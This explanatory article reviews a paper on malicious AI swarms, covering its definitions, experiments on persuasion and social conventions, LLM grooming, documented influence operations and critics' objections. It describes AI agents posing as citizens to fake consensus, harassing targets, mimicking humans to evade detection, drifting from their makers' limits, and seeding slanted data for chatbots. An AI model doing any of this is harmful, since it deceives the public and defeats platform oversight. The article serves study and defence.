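# "How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy": The Paper, Its Evidence, Its Proposed Defences and Its Critics

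## What does the paper claim, and what counts as a malicious AI swarm?

A malicious AI swarm is a group of AI programs that pose as separate people online and work together, with little human direction, to shift what the public thinks or does. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one operator could use such a swarm to run thousands of invented citizens at once, and that real citizens would mistake the result for public agreement. *Science* published their article on 22 January 2026 as a Policy Forum, the journal's format for short arguments about policy.

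Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas R. Kunst, two researchers in Norway, led the work and contributed equally. Schroeder is a research scientist at the institute SINTEF, where he studies coordinated influence with large data sets and simulations. Kunst is a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School. Their 20 co-authors include computer scientists, psychologists, network researchers and a political scientist, as well as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa joined after the team posted a first version, with 21 authors, on 18 May 2025 as a preprint, a manuscript that researchers make public before a journal accepts it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) called that version, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a policy brief.

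That label still fits, because the team ran no experiment for either version and argues from earlier studies, some by its own members. Members of the 22-person team co-wrote at least five of the fifteen works in the *Science* reference list. Most of the works listed test one component, such as persuasion by a chatbot or the way groups of AI agents settle on shared conventions. The team infers that the components will work together in a live campaign. The wording grew more careful between versions, from a single adversary that "can" operate thousands of AI personas in 2025 to one that "could" in 2026.

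### The basic concepts

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then write and converse. An AI agent is an LLM set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a social media account and a memory of what it has done. The SINTEF article *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms* (Hestvik, 2026) describes agentic AI as AI that goes beyond answering and carries out tasks more or less on its own. Several agents that exchange information and divide up work form a multi-agent system. A persona is the invented identity under which an account posts.

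A botnet is a group of automated accounts run by one operator. The accounts traditionally repeat scripted messages, and Schroeder and colleagues compared them to megaphones in the preprint. A botnet is one of several tools for an influence operation, an organised attempt to shape public debate that usually hides who is behind it.

Platforms call much of this activity coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) uses the term for groups of accounts and pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing. The current rule, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. Neither requirement concerns whether the posts are true or whether a person or a machine writes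 them, so paid staff running fake profiles would qualify, as would a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues use "classic" coordinated inauthentic behaviour more narrowly, to mean campaigns that rely on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to push content up a platform's rankings.

### The baseline: Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

The paper's example of what came before AI swarms is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Saint Petersburg company with close links to the Russian government. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, it ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. This took a lot of labour. Fortune (2018) reported that, according to the US indictment, hundreds of people worked in the IRA's online operations, and the "specialists" behind the accounts received lists of American holidays so that they could post something suitable on the day.

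Schroeder and his co-authors call the IRA campaign a "human-driven botnet", a term that covers two different kinds of account. DFRLab's *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019) cites Special Counsel Robert Mueller's finding that the IRA ran accounts in the names of individual Americans and, separately, a network of automated bots that amplified existing content. Schroeder told Hestvik that the 2016 campaign used scripts to tweet the same message over and over, which fits the bots much better than the accounts in Americans' names.

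The *Science* article reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian influence campaign's content on Twitter, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. It cites *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023). They studied 1,496 Americans who had answered repeated surveys during the election campaign and had shared their Twitter account names. They collected every post made in the eight months before the vote by the accounts those people followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and picked out the ones that Twitter had traced to foreign influence campaigns.

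The figures mostly hold up, with two corrections. First, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all *exposures* to Russian posts. Exposures count how often posts appeared in people's feeds, so this does not mean that the group saw 70% of the content. One percent of 1,496 is about fifteen people, so the exact share deserves some caution. A tenth of the respondents accounted for 98% of exposures. Second, Eady and colleagues did not test turnout separately. They counted staying at home only as part of a combined measure that also included switching to the other candidate or to a third party.

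The result on opinions is firmer. The average relationship between exposure and policy positions, ideology and perceived polarisation was around 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out anything above 0.2 for all but one of 18 outcomes. They estimated with a model that the observed exposure, compared with none, changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. These are correlations from one platform, and the study measured posts that could have appeared in a feed, since nobody can know which ones people read.

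How much this case supports the argument about AI depends on why the campaign achieved so little. According to the preprint, human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the IRA's reach, and LLMs remove those limits. In the more guarded *Science* version, Schroeder and colleagues do not attribute the result entirely to technical shortcomings. They point out that the IRA also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, but still use the case to illustrate what human-run operations cost and how slowly they adjust.

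Eady and colleagues stress other causes. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, got about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Political campaigns of every kind also tend to change few votes. Cheaper and better text might help an operator reach a wider audience, but it is much less clear that it would make votes easier to change.

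### The definition and the five capabilities

The preprint had no formal definition of a swarm. The *Science* version has one, in five parts. A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses;
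4. operates with minimal human oversight; and
5. can deploy across platforms.

None of the five parts of the definition mentions deception or political influence, so a retailer's openly labelled customer-service agents could meet all of them if they are read literally. The definition relies on the word "malicious" to convey both, though the article makes clear elsewhere that its subject is agents that impersonate citizens.

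Schroeder and colleagues then list five technical advances that separate swarms from older botnets.

**Fluid coordination** means that each agent in a swarm would adjust to its own surroundings and synchronise with a central node only periodically. An older botnet relies on instructions from its operator, so a defender can find the operation by tracing them. The team also speculates that large swarms might become loose "societies" with their own norms and division of labour, which could even drift from the limits their makers had set. Popular accounts tend to overstate how decentralised this is. BI Norwegian Business School's news release *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026) describes personas working like a hive "instead of one central computer", whereas the article retains a central node with a less distinct role.

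Agents can infiltrate online communities. They can use software that maps who follows whom, which groups matter and what those groups believe, then tailor what they say to each group and win followers there. Older botnets sent much the same message to everyone.

Detection of fake networks has generally relied on similarity between accounts, because hundreds of accounts that post near-identical text at near-identical times are unlikely to be independent. Human-like mimicry, such as realistic profile pictures, local slang and irregular posting times, weakens that signal.

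An early case shows that AI-written posts can leave a botnet only partly disguised. Yang and Menczer, the second of whom is also one of the swarm paper's 22 authors, describe a Twitter botnet in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase that chatbots often produce when they decline a request and that careless operators had let through. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, not all of them bots. Some of these accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and by following those links they found 1,140 accounts that probably used ChatGPT to write their posts. The LLM-generated wording was new, but the accounts shared links as repetitively as older botnets did.

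**Self-optimisation.** Advertisers routinely run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a message to different people and keep the one that works better. With enough feedback, a swarm might run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions much faster than human campaign staff could. BI Norwegian Business School left out both the uncertainty and the need for feedback when it wrote that the AI "constantly runs" these tests. In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues expected people to keep steering swarms in the near term, with the agents making only limited adjustments. They also noted that even a self-optimising swarm cannot improve without a measurable signal of success.

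**Constant presence.** Influence campaigns used to start and stop with elections and budgets, and the people running the accounts got tired. Software can stay in a community for as long as someone pays for it. The team suggests that agents could gain standing there and gradually change the group's language, symbols and sense of identity. This is probably the hardest of the five to check, because any test would have to run for a very long time.

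In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay for a general audience, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst sum up the list by saying that a swarm behaves less like a megaphone and more like a "coordinated social organism". They worry most about voices losing their independence, since a crowd's agreement is informative only if its members made up their own minds.

### A sharper definition and a ladder

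The *Science* definition is hard to apply to a real network of accounts. How little oversight is "minimal"? Does an operation confined to one platform fail the test? Schroeder and Kunst returned to the problem in October 2026 with 13 other researchers, in a study of Mali and Ethiopia. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, separate what a swarm *is* from what it may be able to do. Mimicry and infiltration belong with the abilities, so a clumsy swarm that fools nobody is still a swarm. Five properties make up the thing itself:

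- **Multiplicity:** there are several agents or personas, where a simpler system has one content generator.
- **Coordination:** their actions serve a shared campaign objective, even if each account looks independent.
- **Persistence:** identities, memories or assigned roles last over time.
- **Adaptation:** agents change their behaviour in response to users, platforms, counter-messages or events.
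- **Collective agency:** the system itself can share out tasks, pass on information, revise tactics and move effort around, with less continuous human direction than an ordinary operation needs.

All five come in degrees. Unlike the old definition, the new one names an influence objective, but it is looser in several places. It requires only "partially" persistent identities, replaces minimal oversight with "some degree" of autonomy, and no longer requires swarms to work across platforms. More operations could therefore count as swarms in late 2026 than in January, and anyone who reports finding one will need to say which definition they used.

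To sort the cases in between, Schroeder and colleagues add a ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | Run the operation |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Supports many accounts with distinct identities and aligned content | Still direct most of what the accounts do |
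| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, coordinates across accounts | Supervise less |
| 4. Goal-revising malicious swarms | Also changes intermediate objectives, redistributes tasks and keeps the campaign going through feedback | Need not set each intermediate objective |

The most natural reading of the ladder is that swarms start at level three, though there is some doubt. A campaign at that level already seems to meet the definition, and the researchers treat level four, the only one with "swarm" in its name, as speculative. They set no cut-off for any of the five properties. They expect hybrid operations, in which people supply judgement and credibility while AI supplies volume, to arrive before fully autonomous ones.

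### Three cases that fall short

Someone could fill the web with thousands of AI-written political articles using one model and one publishing script. This may do harm, but no agents keep identities, respond to readers or divide up work. The operation stays on the first level however large it grows, because scale is not part of the October definition.

A network of fake accounts that repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule comes closer to being a malicious AI swarm, because it has many coordinated accounts. But the accounts don't adapt when readers object or the news changes, and they don't decide anything collectively. The network is a traditional botnet, and would still be one if an LLM at the centre reworded each message.

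The third case is one person who runs many accounts with the help of a chatbot. The accounts may show all the outward signs of a swarm, with consistent histories, a common line and changes of course when a message fails. But the person remembers, coordinates and adapts, while the chatbot drafts text on request. Schroeder and colleagues class this as an AI-assisted influence operation. It would move towards the third level as the operator handed over decisions about whom to answer, what to try next and which account to use. An outsider who sees only the posts may be unable to tell how many of these decisions the operator has handed over.

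## By what routes could swarms damage democracy, and what do experiments show?

Most of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe start with a false impression of what other people think. A swarm could post the same view in many online communities, in different words and from accounts with no visible connection, until readers believed that a broad majority held it. The team calls this synthetic consensus.

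The argument has three premises: people judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others seem to think, they assume those others formed their views independently, and one operator can pose as many of those people. If all three hold, an operator can shift opinion without offering a good argument.

Suppose that 600 people take part in an online debate about a new road, and 240 of them (40%) support it. An operator then adds 400 personas, all in favour. Support now appears to be 64% (640 of 1,000 participants), so a minority view looks like the majority view even though no real person has changed their mind. Adding 121 personas would have been enough to create an apparent majority, with 361 supporters among 721 participants.

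This arithmetic assumes that every participant is equally visible, which no platform guarantees. A ranking algorithm might show the new accounts' posts to few people, or promote them if the accounts like one another's posts. The arithmetic also doesn't account for how the 360 real opponents react. Some may reconsider or go quiet, and others may become more committed to their view. The whole route depends on the claim by Schroeder and colleagues that citizens update their opinions on peer norms "more so than evidence", but they cite no study for it.

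An operator might not have to reach many people directly. Schroeder and colleagues point out in their October 2026 study of Mali and Ethiopia that journalists, election monitors and officials who use social media to gauge public opinion could mistake fake agreement online for national opinion. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. The rest might hear the claim on the radio or from a neighbour, without the clues that could have exposed it as fake.

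### What a crowd loses when its members are not independent

The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than an expert's guess because individual errors cancel out, but only to the extent that those errors are independent. Statisticians can express the accuracy lost when errors are correlated as a reduction in the effective number of independent judgements.

Take *n* judgements that all have the same variance, σ², and suppose that any two of them have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent judgements would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

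*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With *n* = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, *m* is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A fairly weak correlation therefore leaves a crowd of a thousand with about as much information as ten independent people. Adding more people barely helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 10 here.

The assumptions of equal variance and equal correlation don't fit a swarm, whose members agree with each other far more than with anyone else, though they are reasonable for a crowd whose members have all read the same news. In the road example, suppose that the 600 people judge independently and the 400 personas all repeat one operator's judgement. A reader who gives every account the same weight then has the equivalent of about six independent judgements, instead of the 600 that the real participants alone would have supplied. This calculation understates the harm because it treats the operator's view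 as an honest guess with random error, when a real operator would push in a chosen direction.

Influence between people can make a crowd perform better or worse. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, cite research in which it left people more confident and less accurate, but also work in which it improved a group's performance, provided that no central figures dominated. They explain that the second premise matters so much because it is usually sensible to believe a claim that comes from several sources, but online those sources may be neither authentic nor independent.

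### Can a committed minority change what people do?

The best evidence here comes from an experiment on people, published several years before ChatGPT was released. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always pushed a different name.

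Where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, the group kept the old name, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, at least 72% of the other participants adopted the new name. In one case, the difference between a failed attempt and a successful one was a single extra confederate.

Schroeder and colleagues cite this study when they suggest that swarms might tip norms into anti-democratic action. The study shows that a determined minority can flip a majority's behaviour, but its players had little reason to care which name won, and they earned money by matching. People have their own reasons for their views on immigration and aren't paid to agree with strangers. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal value. Their model predicted that people with a bias towards the old convention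 would need only a slightly larger push, but they did not test that prediction on people. A swarm would also have to supply a quarter of the encounters that people have, which is much harder than supplying a quarter of the accounts.

### Can AI agents act together?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Baronchelli also worked on the human experiment and the swarm paper. In the standard version, 24 copies of one LLM met in random pairs and chose from ten letters. Each agent could see its last five rounds, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt did not mention a wider group. With all four LLMs tested, the agents still settled on a shared letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

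The team then added agents that always gave a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to switch the group to that letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the LLM and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, where it means about one agent. The results show no general tipping point for AI agents, let alone one that applies to people.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents developed anything spontaneously. They object that the simulation's code makes agents favour a letter once it has matched. They also suspect that the LLMs had been trained on research about such games and were reproducing its results. When they gave the rules to 14 LLMs, most identified the game as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move.

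In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and his co-authors answer that the LLMs took the experiment for a two-player game. If agents had stuck rigidly to their first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn an agreement. The reply is fairly convincing on the group result, though it can't rule out some influence from training data. The dispute hardly matters to someone operating a swarm, because agents that learned to coordinate from their training data are just as useful.

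A simulation closer to an influence operation comes from Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the same LLM, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts. The team compared three settings and ran each three times:

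| | Shared goal only | Agents also know their teammates | Agents also discuss and agree on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

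Orlando and colleagues emphasise that just telling agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as open discussion. If so, a swarm might need very little central command. But according to their appendix, the prompt for that setting also contained explicit instructions for coordination, so the list of teammates may not fully explain the result.

The campaign spread further as coordination increased, but it did not reach a more varied audience, and the number of comments per post stayed flat. The agents were also bad at looking independent. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the simulated ordinary users. Synthetic consensus requires nearly the opposite, posts varied enough to seem independent, although nobody had told these agents to disguise themselves. Because the audience ran on the same LLM as the campaigners, its use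 of a hashtag is weak evidence of how human voters would behave.

The cost of writing the messages looks like a smaller obstacle. Olejnik (2026), summarised in the October study he co-wrote with Schroeder and colleagues, found that small LLMs on ordinary hardware can write short political messages in a given persona's voice, and that software can check them automatically. This supports the premise that one operator can supply many voices. It does not show what a whole campaign would cost, since that also requires accounts that survive and attract followers. Nobody has yet tested these small models in a real coordinated campaign.

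### What if people follow the fake accounts?

Lou and colleagues simulated a platform on which bots spread worthless posts. Each user either posts something new or re-shares an item from a short feed, and more appealing items are more likely to be re-shared. The researchers varied how appealing the bots' posts were and how many bots people followed. In networks of 10,000 accounts, the average quality of what people shared fell abruptly once they followed about 1% of the bots. Beyond that point, making the bots' posts more appealing had little effect.

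Targeting users with many followers was a poor strategy. With few bots in the network it added little harm, and above the 1% level it did less damage than recruiting followers at random, because the junk was concentrated in popular users' feeds and left others relatively clean. This fits with what "How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" suggests, that agents might work from the edges of a network, where early mobilisation often begins, rather than from central positions.

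Truong, Lou and their co-authors published a later version of the model in 2024. It now uses a follower network taken from real data, according to the research team's article in Kiowa County Press, *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2024 version for their claim that agents can infiltrate communities and win followers. But in the 2019 version, infiltration is a setting that the researchers choose. The simulation shows what might happen after people start to follow bots, and cannot show that an AI persona would persuade them to. It also tracks the quality of posts and does not measure anyone's beliefs or votes.

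### How persuasive is one chatbot?

Two large trials tested AI persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made the LLMs up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%, but these gains often came with less accurate claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an LLM that favoured one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do.

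These trials provide the strongest evidence that AI can change political views, but they did not test synthetic consensus, because participants heard arguments from a single chatbot and saw no crowd. The weak effect of tailoring also suggests that swarms may not gain much from adapting their message to each reader. Participants had agreed to a conversation, and such studies usually pay people to take part, whereas social media users can scroll past. In the 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues conceded that field experiments "still find modest, if any, attitude shifts".

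### Other routes to harm

The remaining routes have less evidence behind them. Schroeder and colleagues say they may happen, especially on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity.

A swarm could make agreement across political divides harder by telling each community a different story in the language that community uses. This is hard to reconcile with synthetic consensus, where the swarm makes it look as if such agreement already exists. An operator might want either result at different times, but a theory that predicts both is hard to test unless it also predicts when to expect each.

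Harassment looks more plausible, because it does not depend on changing anyone's mind. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or a politician, adjust to the replies and pass for spontaneous public anger. The target might leave public life before a platform's staff worked out what was happening.

Other people might withdraw because they no longer know who is real. Exposing a swarm could make this worse, so some operators may not mind getting caught. People could also accuse real users of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues see some benefit in a move to private groups, which can have better norms, though people there may meet fewer opposing views. They also expect platforms to step in before too many users leave, since the platforms' income depends on engagement.

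Users and ranking algorithms could also respond to a flood of AI posts by relying on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Celebrities and politicians would then gain attention at the expense of ordinary citizens. Professional news outlets might gain too, so the team leaves open whether the change would be a loss.

Swarms might discourage some groups from voting and mobilise others. "How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" describes hypothetical agents that run thousands of experiments an hour and infer people's voting intentions from their responses. The weak point is feedback, because agents can count clicks and replies but can't see who goes to the polls.

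The longest route ends in emergency rule. Swarms would slowly spread doubt about courts, election commissions and statistics offices until the public accepted a postponed election or a rejected result. Every step would need help from politicians and the news media, and the swarms' contribution would be very hard to determine afterwards.

### LLM grooming

An operator can also target the AI systems that people consult. LLM grooming means filling the web with slanted text so that LLMs are trained on it or retrieve it when they search for an answer. Schroeder and colleagues believe it has already begun, citing "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for LLMs.

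That is evidence about intent, not about whether the text changes what LLMs write. Schroeder and colleagues report in the October study that Waight and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data, and that further training on it made LLMs more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. So the training route can work, at least for a state with a large media system.

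The evidence on Pravda is weaker. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated Kremlin-linked disinformation, and 8% referred to sites like the network's, often with a warning. They blamed data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. However, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported another instance in July 2026.

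A case from the 2026 US midterm campaign shows how a data void can work. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The next day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real former student, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the man in the video. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the fullest account. More than 850,000 people viewed the video within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

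The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims, asked several AI tools about it. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. No company retrains an LLM overnight, so the tools almost certainly picked up the claim through live web search, when few reliable sources had rebutted it.

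Chatbots do better with older falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed familiar election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A new fake video can therefore go unchallenged for some hours.

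Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots and thinks it may just have got lucky. Nobody has reported how many voters saw the false answers or whether any changed their vote. The operation also didn't need a swarm. One video on one account was enough to get a false accusation into Google's search results, and Pravda's copied articles require little more than a publishing script. LLM grooming is therefore a concern even without swarms. A swarm might add accounts that appear to be independent people discussing the claim, which could make a data void look like a well-sourced topic.

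## How large is the threat so far, and what do the doubters say?

Nobody has yet documented a fully autonomous swarm at work in politics. Schroeder and colleagues, who warned of the threat, wrote in their October 2026 study of Mali and Ethiopia that there is "currently no clear evidence" of such swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect hybrid operations to come first.

One form they describe is "cyborg" propaganda. Software drafts many versions of a message, and influencers, activists or apparently ordinary citizens choose one, edit it and post it from their own accounts. This makes a centrally supported campaign look like a grassroots one. A platform that searched only for fake accounts would miss it, because the accounts belong to real people.

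Schroeder and colleagues write in *Science* that AI-supported election interference is "no longer hypothetical". They were referring to two things that don't require a swarm: deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets.

### Where the known cases stand on the ladder

The best-known operations belong on the ladder's first two levels, where AI produces content or supports personas and people run the campaign.

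A propaganda site with ties to Russia, which Morgan Wack and colleagues studied in 2025, is a clear first-level case. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, the site published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but weak evidence of how many people it reaches, since people in a survey read whatever the researchers show them.

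OpenAI reported two more operations in October 2026. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. This is also a first-level operation, because people did most of the work.

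The Iranian operation comes closer to the second level. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy. Ahmed describes almost 100 fabricated stories aimed at small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and quotes Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill as saying legitimate outlets published the invented reporters' work.

A Russian bot farm that the US Justice Department and its partners disrupted in July 2024 also fits the second level. It had 968 accounts on X, many of them posing as Americans. Software generated the personas in bulk, but the operators set the patterns of behaviour they followed. Domestic campaigns use these tools too. Schroeder and colleagues mention a report on an AI-assisted pro-government network in Rwanda.

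Two companies are harder to place. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University, who made them public in 2025. They describe a system that profiles individuals, builds personas to suit them and adapts its messages to their responses. If it works as described, it belongs on the third level. But companies can present plans as finished products in such documents, and GoLaxy denied running a bot network. Doublespeed, a US start-up, sells AI-generated influencers that post from racks of real phones, so their accounts look like those of ordinary users. The technology site 404 Media has linked it to product marketing but not to politics. Its service suggests that a political operator could soon rent much of the equipment for a swarm instead of building it.

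### Were AI agents behind X's 200,000 accounts?

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, for example blaming data centres for high electricity prices. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) treats this as X's first public takedown in years. X itself said that it had "identified" the farm and that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy.

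According to the announcement, some posts carried AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense, but nothing in it indicates that AI agents ran the accounts. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) notes that at least two of the example images had already appeared in a June OpenAI report, which described people in China asking ChatGPT for ways to influence American opinion on data centres. On this evidence, the campaign was a botnet that posted some AI-generated content.

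The number of accounts is not evidence to the contrary. Twitter suspended a China-linked spam network of about the same size in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026).

The campaign also seems to have reached almost nobody. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. One hashtag may not have led him to all 200 accounts, and X has not said what the other 199,800 were doing. Still, far more people heard about the campaign through X's announcement, which had 3.2 million views within days, than saw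 the campaign's posts.

An earlier, less famous purge involved more AI. In July, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts that had been posting automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X presented this as a crackdown on spam and fake engagement. The case shows that AI can run large numbers of social media accounts, but not that those accounts shared a political goal.

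### Is mass persuasion too hard?

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections in democracies. They do not discuss the swarm paper, but much of their argument applies to it.

The doubters start by arguing that even very expensive campaigns persuade few people. Spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion. Yet an analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments also averaged zero. Another team showed political advertisements to two million persuadable voters for eight months and found only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they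 detected no change in turnout or in views of the candidates. Commercial advertising is little more effective, since a 1% increase in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

A defender of the swarm paper could reply that advertisements are the wrong comparison, because viewers know that advertisers want something from them, whereas a swarm would try to change their idea of what their neighbours think. Conversations with an LLM also outperformed typical video advertisements in the trial by Lin and colleagues. These arguments leave the threat possible but don't show that it is large. Nobody has tested synthetic consensus on voters in a real election, and until somebody does, the record of mass persuasion is a reason to expect a small effect.

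Simon and Altay also argue that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI in recent elections. Schroeder and his co-authors largely accept this. In the *Science* article, they call domestic political elites "among the most prolific sources" of misleading information. The two sides disagree about whether AI adds much to what such politicians can already do.

Inga Trauthig, who studies propaganda, expects politicians to be slow to hand control of their campaigns to AI. This is plausible for a party that would have to answer for whatever its agents posted. It applies less to a foreign intelligence service, which does not face the voters, or to a contractor whose client can deny knowing anything. Schroeder and colleagues think the most immediate risk in conflict-affected African states comes from governments and their domestic challengers, who may also worry less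 about having to answer for what their agents post. A hybrid operation also lets a cautious politician use AI without giving up control. Trauthig's point is therefore a better reason to expect politicians to reach the ladder's upper levels slowly than to expect them to avoid AI.

### Is distribution the real bottleneck?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for a different reason. They argue that an influence operation's main difficulty is getting people to see its misinformation, and that generative AI makes misinformation easier to produce but does not make this easier.

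Past operations support the doubters. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six fake networks that had targeted the US midterms. It had linked three to China and three to Iran. DiResta, whose team at the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed the data, reports that the networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, received no likes. Better writing would not have helped much if nobody saw the tweets. DiResta's rule for such cases is not to treat evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

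"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" argues that agents would win followers of their own, so AI would handle distribution as well as writing. This would be a real difference from a botnet that posts without an audience. But the evidence for this claim comes mostly from simulations that assume such a following, and no known campaign has yet built a large one this way.

The Iranian operation's AI-written comments drew little attention, but its invented journalists got their articles into outlets that already had readers. ChatGPT made the personas convincing enough for editors to publish them. The case suggests that production and distribution are less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, although it involved only seven bylines, not thousands of agents.

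### What eleven false stories about Zelenskyy achieved

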